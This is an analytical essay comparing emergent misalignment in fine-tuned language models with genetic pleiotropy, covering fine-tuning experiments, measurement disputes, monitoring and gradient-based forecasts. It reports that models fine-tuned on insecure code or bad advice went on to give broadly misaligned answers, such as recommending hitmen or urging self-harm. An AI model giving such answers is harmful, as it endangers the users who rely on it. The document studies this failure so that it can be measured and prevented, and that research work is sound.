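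Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how misalignment spreads across topics and tasks. They built training sets from three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), fine-tuned a model on each of the 12 combinations, and tested it on all the others. The level of misalignment varied little with the topic but much more with the task, and was usually highest on the task the model had trained on. Misalignment spread readily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

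A malicious character might be present in every task even if it shows less in summaries, because some tasks leave less room for malice. Askin and colleagues had a judge rate how much opportunity each prompt gave for a harmful but coherent answer, and prompts with more opportunity got more misaligned answers.

To remove villains from the experiment, they also trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Every task in it has two acceptable answers. For instance, the model might repeat either the last or the first step of a sequence. The researchers called one kind of answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", trained the model to give the aligned kind everywhere, and then fine-tuned it on the misaligned kind in a single combination of topic and task. The misaligned kind spread to other combinations, mostly to similar tasks, and it spread further from tasks that the model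 had learned well. The language contains no malice, no author and no story about either, so this kind of spread doesn't require a human-like character. The model may still have a shared variable, because it had seen both kinds of answer during its original training and may have learned something like a general switch between them.

Yeast offers a parallel to incidental side effects. *Decoupling gene functions from knockout effects by evolutionary analyses* examines *HAP4*, a gene whose protein works in a group of four to control other genes. Deleting *HAP4* changes the activity of many genes, some clustered in related processes but most scattered across unrelated ones. The clustered changes also appear when researchers delete the gene for one of its partner proteins, but the scattered changes mostly do not, and closely related yeasts do not share them. One could sort the side effects of fine-tuning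 similarly, by checking which recur when different datasets teach the same lesson. Those that recur might come from a shared intermediate step, and the rest might be accidents of a particular training run.

### Which kind of pleiotropy it resembles

Of the biological examples, *HIS7* and the shared supply of ATP are probably closer to emergent misalignment than sickle cell disease is. Writing insecure code and recommending a hitman both seem to depend on something that many behaviors share and that fine-tuning changes, rather than one causing the other. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues would call this vertical pleiotropy, since their definition includes shared influences. On Zhang's stricter definition, it is vertical only if the activity of the persona directions counts as a separate trait. The label matters in practice because acting on the shared representation might improve a fine-tuned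 model's other answers, whereas screening out its insecure code would not.

Some of the pleiotropy may still be horizontal. In both studies that deleted the persona directions from a fine-tuned model, some misalignment remained. Most of the change in Nadaf's log-probability measure also occurs when the model is fine-tuned on harmless data, and he could not identify why.

The route also seems to depend on the fine-tuning method, even when the data are the same. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, although the model wrote insecure code somewhat more often at rank 64. When they trained all the weights, the share was about 0.3%, and the activations moved slightly away from the persona direction instead of toward it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a very small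 adapter has too little room to learn the narrow skill, so it uses a character the model already has, while a larger change can build the skill separately. This complements Nadaf's deletion experiment, because here the narrow behavior remains while the broad misalignment nearly disappears. But changing the method changes many things at once, smaller models did not show the pattern, and training on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment (about 22%) even when all the weights were trained.

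Zhang argues that pleiotropy belongs to mutations more than to genes; different *CFTR* mutations, for example, can cause different symptoms. Likewise, fine-tuning a given model on insecure code can change its other behaviors to different degrees. The best experiment for separating the accounts would hold the persona directions fixed throughout training, leave the narrow behavior demonstrably intact, and then measure the model's other behaviors. Nadaf's version met the first condition but not the second.

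## How many behaviors one change affects

Biologists describe how widely a mutation acts by its degree of pleiotropy, meaning the number of traits it affects, or their share of all the traits that someone measured. A similar number for fine-tuning would let researchers compare one update with another and check forecasts against outcomes. Suppose a change shifts trait *i* by $\Delta_i$, and a researcher registers the shift only if it is larger than a threshold $c_i$. The degree of pleiotropy over *m* traits is then

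$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\,|\Delta_i| > c_i\,\right]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The researcher chooses both the list of traits and the thresholds, and the answer depends heavily on both.

### Which traits to count

An organism has an almost unlimited number of traits, and many of them are nearly the same. Zhang gives the example of a tree's height and twice its height, which nobody would count as two traits. The lengths of a person's left and right arms are harder to classify, and those of the left arm and left leg are harder still. Correlations between traits can take any value from −1 to 1, so there is no natural cutoff for counting two traits as one. In practice, researchers usually count everything they measured and drop only traits that are perfectly correlated. A list with ten measurements of the jaw will make a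 jaw mutation look more pleiotropic than a list with one.

How researchers discovered a mutation also affects which traits they check. Someone who has found a mutation that causes heart disease will tend to look for other effects on the heart. Checking every mutation against the same list of traits makes the comparison fairer, but a mutation that acts mainly on an organ missing from the list will look harmless.

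One way around this is to count at two levels. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, which draws on about 100,000 studies of human genetic variation, counts the diseases linked to each gene and then the broad medical areas they fall into. The second count is more conservative because related diseases inflate the first. *CDKN2B*, a gene that helps suppress tumors, is linked to the most diseases, 148, but they fall into only 21 areas. Of the 8,285 genes linked to any disease, 64% are linked to more than one disease and 57% to more than one area. The two counts rank the genes in nearly the same order (correlation 0.92), so the choice between them affects the totals much more than the ranking. If the same held for fine-tuned models, people could agree on which of two updates had broader effects without agreeing on what counts as a separate behavior.

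### Most mutations affect few of the measured traits

Zhang collects the available counts, some of which appear below. The studies that deleted or silenced genes used reverse genetics, while the others started with differences in traits and traced them to their genetic causes.

| Changes | Traits measured | Median number affected | Share of traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 DNA regions in mice | 70 traits of the skeleton | 6 | 8.6% |
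| 26 DNA regions in stickleback fish | 54 traits of body shape | 1 | 1.9% |
| Human genes | 558 diseases and other traits | 5 | 0.9% |
| Yeast gene deletions | 279 traits of cell shape | 7 | 2.5% |
| Yeast gene deletions | Growth in 22 environments | 2 | 9% |
| Silenced nematode genes | 44 traits of the early embryo | 4 | 9% |
| Mouse gene deletions | 308 traits of body and function | 6 | 2% |

All of these distributions are roughly L-shaped, with most genes or regions affecting a few traits and a few affecting many. The two most pleiotropic human genes, *TNXB* and *ATF6B*, each affect 123 of the 558 traits, or 22%. The human median also leaves out genes with no detected effect at all, so a typical gene would score even lower if they were included. (The links between genes and traits also cluster into modules, which matters later for the question of what makes behaviors separable.)

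The percentages are not comparable from row to row because they depend on which traits were tested. Deleting yeast genes affects 2.5% of the traits on one list and 9% on another. Likewise, figures such as "this update changed 10% of behaviors" would be comparable only if everyone used the same tests.

### Does every mutation affect every trait?

Theorists long assumed that every mutation affects every trait, an idea called universal pleiotropy. It follows from a model that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. He treated each trait as one dimension of a space and each organism as a point in it, so a mutation moves that point. A move in a random direction almost always shifts the point at least slightly along every dimension, which means that every trait changes.

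The L-shaped counts don't necessarily refute this, because they may only show that small effects are hard to detect. William Hill and Xu-Sheng Zhang argued this in *On the Pleiotropic Structure of the Genotype–Phenotype Map and the Evolvability of Complex Organisms* (2012), showing that models in which every gene affects every trait, by varying amounts, can produce counts much like the experimental ones. Paaby and Rockman, in *The Many Faces of Pleiotropy* (2013), also warned against treating limited detection as evidence of limited pleiotropy.

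A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a mutation affects every trait, with effects that follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. Each measurement also has an error with standard deviation *s*, and the researcher registers an effect when the measured value is more than 1.96*s* from zero. The expected share of traits registered is

$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.96}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/s^2}}\right)$$

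where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is half of *s*, the researcher registers about 8% of the traits, including some false alarms. If σ equals *s*, the share is 17%, and if σ is three times *s*, it is 54%. All three mutations affect every trait. The count differs only because their effects differ in size relative to the measurement error.

Zhang accepts that the yeast, nematode and mouse counts could be too low for this reason. But he rejects universal pleiotropy as a scientific hypothesis, because its defenders can answer any negative result by asking for a larger study. Also, if every gene affected every trait, it would be meaningless to say that a gene affects a trait.

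Human data give the critics of low counts some support. *The Human Pleiotropic Map* reports that the number of diseases per gene has grown exponentially as studies have become larger and more numerous, with no sign of leveling off. For individual variants, the estimated power to detect effects accounts for 14.7% of the variation in the number of diseases, while a model with all the measured factors accounts for 17.7%. *Pleiotropy or linkage?* reports low detection rates for true pleiotropy even with a sample of 1,000 individuals, especially when many genes with small effects influence each trait. *HOPS*, another analysis of human variation, favors the view that cells are networks so densely connected that disturbing one part at least slightly affects everything that type of cell influences. A low count is therefore better evidence that the other effects are small than that they don't exist,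 although these findings don't prove that every mutation affects every trait.

Something close to universal pleiotropy probably holds for language models. Almost any change to the weights will alter the probability of almost any answer at least slightly, and researchers can often compute those probabilities directly. So the useful question is how large a change in probability has to be before it matters.

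Evolutionary biologists can count an effect as relevant if natural selection can act on it despite the random fluctuations in a finite population. Zhang puts the smallest relevant change in a trait at $1/(kN_e)$, where $N_e$ is the effective population size and *k* measures how strongly the trait affects survival and reproduction. With *k* = 0.1 and $N_e$ at a million, this is 0.001% of the trait's normal value, which almost no instrument could detect. But in a small population, a clearly measurable change in an unimportant trait may make no difference to evolution.

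The threshold for a deployed model should instead depend on how much the model is used and how harmful a bad answer would be. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand conversations, a test with 100 answers will probably miss it, but a service with a million conversations a day will produce about a thousand of them daily. If a test finds no bad answers among *n* independent ones, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 answers for each behavior, with no bad ones among them.

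### Measuring the spread of effects

Counting the affected traits ignores the size of each effect. A mutation that barely crosses the threshold for five traits gets the same count as one that changes five traits drastically. Zhang therefore suggests a measure without a threshold, based on the yeast deletions and their 279 traits of cell shape. Researchers divided each effect by the normal variation of that trait among unmodified cells. For most deletions, the resulting values formed a bell curve centered near zero, and its width varied greatly between deletions. Deletions with wider curves also had more individually significant effects. The width can therefore be used instead of the count, and it should depend less on the sensitivity of the instruments.

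Mutations that affect more traits also tend to affect each one more strongly. Zhang writes the total size of a mutation's effects as $T = an^b$, where *n* is the number of traits affected. The estimates of *b* are 0.60 for yeast and 0.72 for the plant *Arabidopsis*, both above the 0.5 expected if the effect per trait did not depend on *n*. However, the calculation above would also produce this pattern, because raising σ pushes more effects over the threshold and makes them larger. *HOPS* scores human variants separately for the size of their effects and the number of traits, and the two scores largely agree. The exceptions include some variants with large effects on few traits, which a single measure of breadth would misdescribe.

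Applying the yeast measure to models would require one correction. The width of a curve says nothing about its center, and if fine-tuning made every behavior worse by exactly the same amount, the width would be zero. In yeast this hardly matters, because the effects are centered near zero. For fine-tuned models a better choice would be the root mean square,

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i^2}$$

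where $z_i$ is the shift in behavior *i* divided by that behavior's normal variation. This is a suggestion drawn from the comparison with yeast and not an established measure. It also requires some idea of what "normal variation" means for a model, which ordinary before-and-after tests do not provide.

### The dispute over question sets

Most studies of emergent misalignment report the rate of bad answers instead of the number of behaviors affected. Researchers usually discard answers that a judge model scores below 50 out of 100 for coherence, and count the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment. An average rate of 20% over eight questions can mean that the model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time on every question, or 80% of the time on two questions and never on the other six. In genetic terms, the fine-tuning affects more traits in the first case, and fewer traits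 more strongly in the second.

The insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, and about 6% of the time on another 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. These are the two best-known figures for the model, and the choice of questions explains much of the gap between them. Pooling all 56 questions with equal weight would give about 8%.

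Critics attribute the headline number to selection, since the team did not explain how it chose the eight questions. They add that the "jailbroken" control model, which the team trained to comply with harmful requests, gave misaligned answers at nearly the same rate (5.2%) on the 48 questions. If so, the larger set shows the general effect less clearly and does not distinguish two kinds of damage that looked quite different on the eight.

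In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues reply that they wrote the 48 questions to check that the effect was not an artifact of the original eight, and that it persists on the new questions. They add that the fine-tuned model also did worse on two large outside benchmarks, one on ethical choices in text-based games and one on common falsehoods, and that GPT-4.1 showed much higher rates of misalignment on the 48 questions than GPT-4o. They also found misalignment in GPT-4o at lower temperatures, where answers vary less. They think the exact rate is not that important because it varies with the model and the prompt, and they consider a model that tells users to kill themselves a serious problem even if it does so a few percent of the time.

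Choosing questions that bring out emergent misalignment is a reasonable way to show that it exists. It is much less helpful for measuring breadth, because the resulting average cannot be used to estimate the rate for questions in general. For the same model, a forecast of "20% misaligned" would be right on the selected questions but wrong on a broader set.

A second dispute about what "broad" means resembles the problem of the left arm and the left leg. Later studies got higher rates of misalignment by training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Critics object that most of the test questions also ask for advice, so the misalignment has crossed topics but stayed within one kind of task. The researchers who made those datasets reply that a wrong vitamin recommendation is far in subject from a pyramid scheme or the murder of a husband. Both descriptions are accurate. Askin and colleagues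 found that misalignment varied more with the task than with the topic, which suggests that future test sets should vary the two separately and should not count ten advice questions as ten independent behaviors.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues show that a fine-tuned model's harmlessness score depends heavily on the questions it is asked. One model's average scores on individual questions ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning schedules and tested it on three sets of questions. Harmlessness averaged about 68 on ordinary user questions, 48 on a 24-question set from the original study, and 22 on a benchmark of questions about harm. These are final scores, not changes from the original model, but they show that no single set of questions can represent a model's overall behavior.

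Results from a short test are also unstable. The team looked for pairs of training runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned, since such a pair might show how to learn the task without the damage. On 24 questions, the largest alignment gap in such a pair was 16 to 17 points, even with 100 answers to each question. On sets of 200 or more questions, the largest gap fell to between about 1.5 and 4 points. Collecting more answers to the same few questions doesn't fix this, because the uncertainty comes from which questions are on the list.

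### A control for harmless drift

Fine-tuning on harmless data also changes a model. Zhang and colleagues made two training sets from the same chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, one with the answers readers had voted highest and one with those voted lowest. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, although the low-voted answers caused more, so the bad chemistry did not account for all of it. Similarly, most of the shift in Nadaf's log-probability measure appeared after harmless training.

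The total distance that fine-tuning moves a model's activations is also a poor measure of how many behaviors have changed for the worse, though the direction of the movement may still be informative. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked the activations of four open models along seven directions, which stand for properties such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and compared harmless and dangerous training on matched data. In one model, the harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but misaligned answers never exceeded 0.46%. Two other runs, on a Llama model, moved about equally far along the main axis of change, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%.

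One remedy is to measure harmless drift first and count only what exceeds it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, do this in a benchmark of 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. They fine-tune each model on six harmless sets of questions and answers, in subjects like astronomy and music theory, and record how far each failure mode shifts. For each failure mode, they average the six shifts to get $\bar{d}$, calculate their standard deviation $s_d$, and set the threshold at

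$$\tau = \bar{d} + K s_d$$

They choose *K* for each model so that harmless training crosses the threshold at most about 5% of the time. A failure mode counts as affected only if its shift is above τ and statistically significant. The τ requirement excludes small shifts, since with 200 questions even a shift of half a percentage point can be statistically significant.

Under this rule, about 22% of the cases in their main test set count as affected, where a case is one model, one dataset and one failure mode. In a simulation, increasing the answers per question from 5 to 80 raised this share only from 19.5% to 22.9%. Human disease counts, by contrast, keep climbing as studies grow. The threshold probably explains the difference, because it deliberately excludes most of the small effects that more data would reveal.

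The control's standard deviation comes from only six runs, so it is itself uncertain by roughly 30%. The harmless sets all contain factual questions and answers, so they may not show how far a model drifts after harmless training on code or conversation. The rule can also understate a change's breadth because it counts only increases in bad behavior, whereas biologists count changes in either direction. For example, *The Human Pleiotropic Map* reports that one variant of the human gene *APOE* raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and lowers the risk of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Similarly, an update that made a model refuse too many requests might also reduce its compliance with dangerous ones, and the rule would count only the first effect.

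### Several lessons in one dataset

A study can correctly count the traits that a region of the genome affects and still be wrong about the cause. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together. If one affects height and its neighbor affects blood pressure, a study may trace both traits to the same region and credit them to a single gene. Geneticists call this statistical pleiotropy, as distinct from biological pleiotropy, in which one mutation causes both effects. The mouse study in the table used 471 markers to cover the whole genome, so some of its 120 regions may well contain several relevant genes. With more markers and more animals, researchers can divide the regions more finely, and Zhang notes that this lowers the apparent pleiotropy.

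Fine-tuning only partly avoids the problem. Researchers know which update they made, and that it caused whatever changed. But people usually want to know what the narrow lesson did, and a dataset can contain several lessons that always occur together. One dataset that Chen and colleagues made to teach hallucination consists of medical answers with invented statistics and sources, all stated with complete confidence. If a model trained on it later invents facts and also hides its uncertainty, there are two possible explanations. Learning to invent facts may have made the model overconfident, which would be a real spread from one behavior to another, or the dataset may have taught both habits at once.

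Insecure code raises similar doubts. Each response contains a vulnerability, hides it from the user and offers no explanation. A referee in the *Peer Review File* suspected that the data also taught hostile vocabulary such as "exploit", "kill" and "payload". Betley and colleagues replied that "exploit" and "kill" do not occur in the data, and that "payload" occurs five times in 6,000 examples, always as part of an ordinary function call. The educational control is stronger evidence against this explanation, because it uses the same code but did not have the same effect. For the number sequences, the team trained models on numbers that GPT-4o had produced with a harmless instruction or none at all, and those models showed almost no misalignment.

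In "subliminal learning", a model picks up traits of the model that generated its training data, even when the data seem unrelated to those traits. Zhang and colleagues used chemistry answers written by humans partly to avoid this. The number sequences came from a model instructed to be evil, so their effect could come from the numbers' bad associations, from subliminal learning, or from both. The harmless controls show that the evil instruction mattered, but they can't separate these two explanations.

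Geneticists separate neighboring genes by finding individuals who inherited one without the other. Researchers who fine-tune models can build the equivalent on purpose. For the medical dataset, they would write four versions, with true or invented facts and in a confident or cautious tone, and train a copy of the model on each. If $y_{ab}$ is the rate of some unrelated behavior, with *a* = 1 for invented facts and *b* = 1 for a confident tone, the effect of inventing facts in a cautious tone is $y_{10} - y_{00}$. The difference

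$$(y_{11} - y_{10}) - (y_{01} - y_{00})$$

shows whether the two lessons together do more than the sum of their separate effects. This costs four training runs instead of one, and it only works for lessons that somebody has thought of.

### The domestication syndrome

These problems can combine, as they have in a long-running dispute about tame foxes. Many domestic mammals have features that their wild relatives lack, such as white patches, floppy ears and shorter muzzles. Biologists call this set of features the domestication syndrome. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, selecting only for tameness toward people. After eight to ten generations, some of the foxes also had white patches, floppy ears and curly tails. Selecting for one behavior appeared to have changed several unrelated traits.

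Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals*, proposed a common cause. Neural crest cells migrate through the early embryo and become pigment cells, parts of the skull and teeth, and the part of the adrenal glands that releases adrenaline. Breeders who choose animals with a weaker fear response may unintentionally select for slightly fewer or less active neural crest cells, which would also produce paler patches and altered ears and jaws. Like the persona account of emergent misalignment, this hypothesis explains seemingly unrelated effects by a single intermediate step.

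Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) questioned whether the domestication syndrome exists. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, they traced Belyaev's animals to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late 19th century. Photographs taken there long before the experiment show tame foxes with white patches, so at least some of the supposedly new traits existed before Belyaev began. Lord and colleagues also reviewed other domestic species and found little evidence that the full set of traits regularly appears together.

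Lyudmila Trut, who had run the experiment for decades, replied with two colleagues in *Belyaev's and PEI's Foxes* (2020) that the Canadian foxes behaved very differently from her selected animals. In *Straw Foxes* (2020), the archaeologist Melinda Zeder objected that Lord and colleagues had tested an unreasonably strict version of the syndrome, since its supporters do not expect every trait in every species. The neural crest explanation also remains contested. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) argued that the genetic evidence does not support a unified cause, and Wilkins and colleagues defended the explanation the same year.

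The most useful evidence is the comparison in Trut's *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) between foxes bred for tameness and farm foxes that were not. A white star on the face occurred in about 12% of the tame foxes and 0.7% of the others, while floppy ears occurred in 0.23% and 0.17%. Listing both as traits that "appeared" during the experiment hides this difference. Even the star may not be an effect of genes for tameness, because neighboring genes or chance in a small breeding population could also have made it common.

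On the point that Lord and colleagues raised, the evidence for emergent misalignment is stronger than the evidence from the foxes, because the original model can still be tested. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions before fine-tuning, so the behavior was not already common in the starting model. However, the persona experiments suggest that the capacity for it may have been there, and an unmodified model's clean score on a short test doesn't measure how easily a narrow change would bring it out.

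## Predicting side effects from gradients

Long before anyone could calculate the size of the effect, breeders knew that selecting for one trait changes others. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin observed that pigeons with longer beaks have larger feet, and warned that breeding for one peculiarity will almost certainly alter other parts of the animal by accident. Geneticists call such a change a correlated response and have an equation for its size. The effect of a training step on a neural network follows an equation of much the same form, and researchers can compute its terms before fine-tuning begins.

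### The correlated response

Russell Lande published the general equation in 1979, in a paper on the evolution of brain and body size. Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, write it as

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here $\Delta \bar{z}$ lists the change in each trait's average from one generation to the next. The selection gradient β lists the strength of selection on each trait, measured as the amount by which relative fitness rises when that trait increases by one unit and the others stay the same. Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. The G matrix has the heritable variance of each trait on the diagonal and the heritable covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere.

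The equation follows from counting offspring. Let *w* be relative fitness, which averages 1, and let $a_j$ be the part of trait *j* that an individual passes on. Each parent counts in the next generation in proportion to its offspring, so the average changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z}_j = \operatorname{mean}(w\,a_j) - \operatorname{mean}(a_j) = \operatorname{Cov}(w, a_j)$$

We can approximate fitness as a sum of contributions from all the traits, $w = 1 + \sum_k \beta_k (z_k - \bar{z}_k)$, plus an error unrelated to anything heritable. Substituting this into the covariance gives $\sum_k G_{jk}\beta_k$, which is row *j* of Lande's equation.

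Suppose two traits each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. A breeder selects on the first with strength 1 and ignores the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first trait rises by 1 and the second by 0.8, although the second has no effect on which animals breed. With a covariance of −0.8 the second trait would fall by 0.8, and with a covariance of zero it would not change. The side effect can also be larger than the intended change. If the second trait had twice the standard deviation and the correlation were still 0.8, the covariance would be 1.6 and the second trait would rise by 1.6. Comparing the sizes of the two changes only makes sense if both traits are on a common scale. As Hansen and Houle point out, it is meaningless to call one trait more evolvable in centimeters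 than another is in grams.

With more traits, each one changes partly because of selection on itself and partly because of selection on the others. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, which concerns the plant *Brassica rapa*, calculates the two parts separately:

$$\Delta \bar{z}_i = \underbrace{G_{ii}\beta_i}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij}\beta_j}_{\text{indirect}}$$

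The indirect part causes most of the problems in practice, because the sum has to include every trait under selection. If the example includes a third trait, with a covariance of −0.9 with the first and selection of 1.5 on it, the first trait changes by 1 − 1.35 = −0.35. It falls even though selection favors an increase. A biologist who had not measured the third trait would have predicted a rise of 1. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, traits in natural populations often fail to evolve, or evolve in the opposite direction from the prediction, because they are correlated with unmeasured traits.

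G is hard to measure in full because *k* traits require *k*(*k* + 1)/2 separate entries, or 136 for 16 traits. Hansen and Houle note that researchers have rarely estimated both G and β in the same population. Still, G can indicate the direction of change even where exact predictions fail. Hansen and Houle compared species in the fruit fly family and found that wing shape had diverged in directions with relatively large heritable variation.

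### The same calculation for a gradient step

Let $B_j(\theta)$ be a number that measures behavior *j* of a model with weights θ, such as the log-probability of a particular harmful answer. Its gradient, $\nabla B_j$, lists how fast $B_j$ rises as each weight increases. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇*L*, where *L* is the training loss. If the step is small, the behavior changes by approximately

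$$\Delta B_j \approx \nabla B_j \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\, \nabla B_j \cdot \nabla L$$

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. If the changes that lower the loss also raise $B_j$, the behavior increases as a side effect. If the two gradients involve different weights, or if the positive and negative products cancel, the behavior stays about the same.

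To put this in Lande's form, suppose that the loss depends on the weights only through the behaviors on some list. Let $s_k = -\partial L/\partial B_k$ be the pressure that training puts on behavior *k*. The chain rule then gives

$$\Delta B_j \approx \eta \sum_k K_{jk}\, s_k, \qquad K_{jk} = \nabla B_j \cdot \nabla B_k$$

The table of gradient inner products, *K*, takes the place of G, and *s* takes the place of β. The match between *s* and β is close, because *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines β, the selection gradient, as the derivative of log mean fitness with respect to the average trait, and *s* is the derivative of the negative loss with respect to a behavior.

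A model with two weights can reproduce the breeder's example. Suppose the gradient of behavior 1 is (1, 0) and that of behavior 2 is (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their inner product is 0.8. If training pushes only behavior 1 upward, with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move by (0.1, 0). Behavior 1 rises by 0.1 and behavior 2 by 0.08. As long as the table stays the same, further steps keep this ratio, so a total rise of 1 in behavior 1 comes with a rise of 0.8 in behavior 2.

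Side effects should in one respect be easier to forecast for models than for organisms. A biologist has to know every trait under selection, but a researcher who fine-tunes a model has the whole loss and can use ∇*L* directly, without splitting it into behaviors. If the researcher doesn't think to include a behavior, there is no forecast for it, but the omission doesn't affect the forecasts for other behaviors.

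### Where the two tables differ

G describes how the members of a population differ from each other, while *K* describes a single model at a single point in training. To see what follows from this, suppose that each trait is a simple sum of the effects of many genetic variants. Let *J* be the table of those effects, with a row for each trait, and let *V* be the table of variances and covariances of the variants in the population. For the model, let *J* hold the gradients of the behaviors instead. Then

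$$G = J V J^{\top}, \qquad K = J J^{\top}$$

The difference between *G* and *K* is *V*. A gene that affects both traits adds nothing to *G* if every animal carries the same version of it, because selection needs variation to act on. Training can change any weight that isn't frozen, even if every copy of the model has the same value there. *V* can also link traits that share no genes, when neighboring genes tend to be inherited together, whereas *K* can link two behaviors only if some of the same weights affect both. So *K* is arguably a more direct measure of pleiotropy than *G*.

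Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits both processes into one formula:

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

The force *f* is the slope of performance, and the metric *M* rescales that slope in each direction. The bias *b* covers effects such as momentum, where earlier steps carry over into later ones, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, θ is a list of average traits and *M* is their covariance matrix. In plain gradient descent, θ is the list of weights and *M* scales all directions equally. Frank also shows how the first case becomes the second as a population shrinks toward a single point. The covariances shrink to zero and the regression slopes become ordinary gradients, so the metric must come from something other than variation in the population.

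Frank states that the formula is a way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. So the fact that natural selection and gradient descent both fit it is not evidence that they have similar side effects. The formula is more useful for locating the differences between them, many of which are in *M*.

*M* matters for language models because developers seldom use plain gradient descent. A common alternative, Adam, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step both averages contain only one gradient, *g*, so each weight changes by

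$$-\eta\,\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon} \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every weight with an appreciable gradient moves by the same amount, however small that gradient was.

Adam's rescaling of each weight's gradient can greatly enlarge a side effect. Suppose the loss has gradient (1, 0.01), the intended behavior depends only on the first weight, and an unrelated behavior depends equally strongly on only the second. Under plain gradient descent, the unrelated behavior changes 1% as much as the intended one. Under Adam's first step, both change by the same amount. A forecast therefore has to use $\nabla B_j \cdot \Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the update the optimizer will make, instead of the simple table *K*.

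Both tables also change over time. Biologists often find that some features of G are remarkably constant, although theorists have struggled to derive when it should be stable. For a model, the total change over *T* steps is roughly

$$\Delta B_j \approx \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla B_j(\theta_t) \cdot \Delta\theta_t$$

and before training starts a researcher can compute only the first term. Whether that term is a good guide to the rest depends on how much the gradients change along the way.

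### Natural selection, breeding and training

People more often compare training with evolution when arguing about whether training can give AI systems the goals their developers want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can't rely on training to do this. Natural selection favored only reproduction, yet it produced humans, who use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to fail in a similar way to produce the goals developers intend.

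Fine-tuning resembles selective breeding in that developers choose the data and rewards, as breeders choose which animals to mate. One could argue that this makes dogs a better comparison than humans, and people have bred most dogs successfully to be friendly companions. But a breeder chooses only β in Lande's equation, and the correlated responses also depend on G, which comes from the population. Likewise, developers choose the loss, but the gradients of all the other behaviors come from the model's earlier training. Choosing the target carefully is therefore not enough to prevent emergent misalignment. For example, people who train a model on insecure code can end up with one that gives advice about hitmen, even though they didn't train it to do that.

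Gradient descent is more precise than breeding. A breeder has to wait for useful variation and can only accept or reject whole animals, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in response to every example. Others therefore object that breeding is too crude a comparison. But gradient descent uses that precision only to reduce the loss. A model with billions of weights may well be able to learn the narrow task without changing its other behaviors, but the loss doesn't favor that solution over ones that do change them.

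Another objection is that a language model can represent ideas such as "what the user would want", and training can tie the model's behavior to them, whereas no breeder could put such ideas into a genome. This might make good behavior easier to teach, but it might also make side effects larger, because many behaviors that draw on the same idea would have overlapping gradients. The persona experiments seem to show something like this with bad characters.

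Learning in the brain may resemble fine-tuning more closely than either kind of selection does, since it also adjusts many connections at once. But people do not usually change character after a few thousand exercises in writing bad code, so this comparison would not have led anyone to predict emergent misalignment either.

### How nearly linear fine-tuning is

The first-order forecast would hold for a whole training run if the model's outputs were a linear function of its weights, because the gradients would then never change. A table like *K* is a neural tangent kernel when its entries compare the gradients of the model's outputs on different inputs. Theorists have proved that this kernel stays constant during training for extremely wide networks. Real language models have finite width, but fine-tuning usually changes their weights only slightly, which makes approximate linearity plausible.

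Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, worked out when the approximation is good. They add a penalty that pulls the weights back toward their starting values, with strength λ, and show that after training for time *t* the weights have moved no farther than

$$\lVert \theta_t - \theta_0 \rVert \le C\,\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

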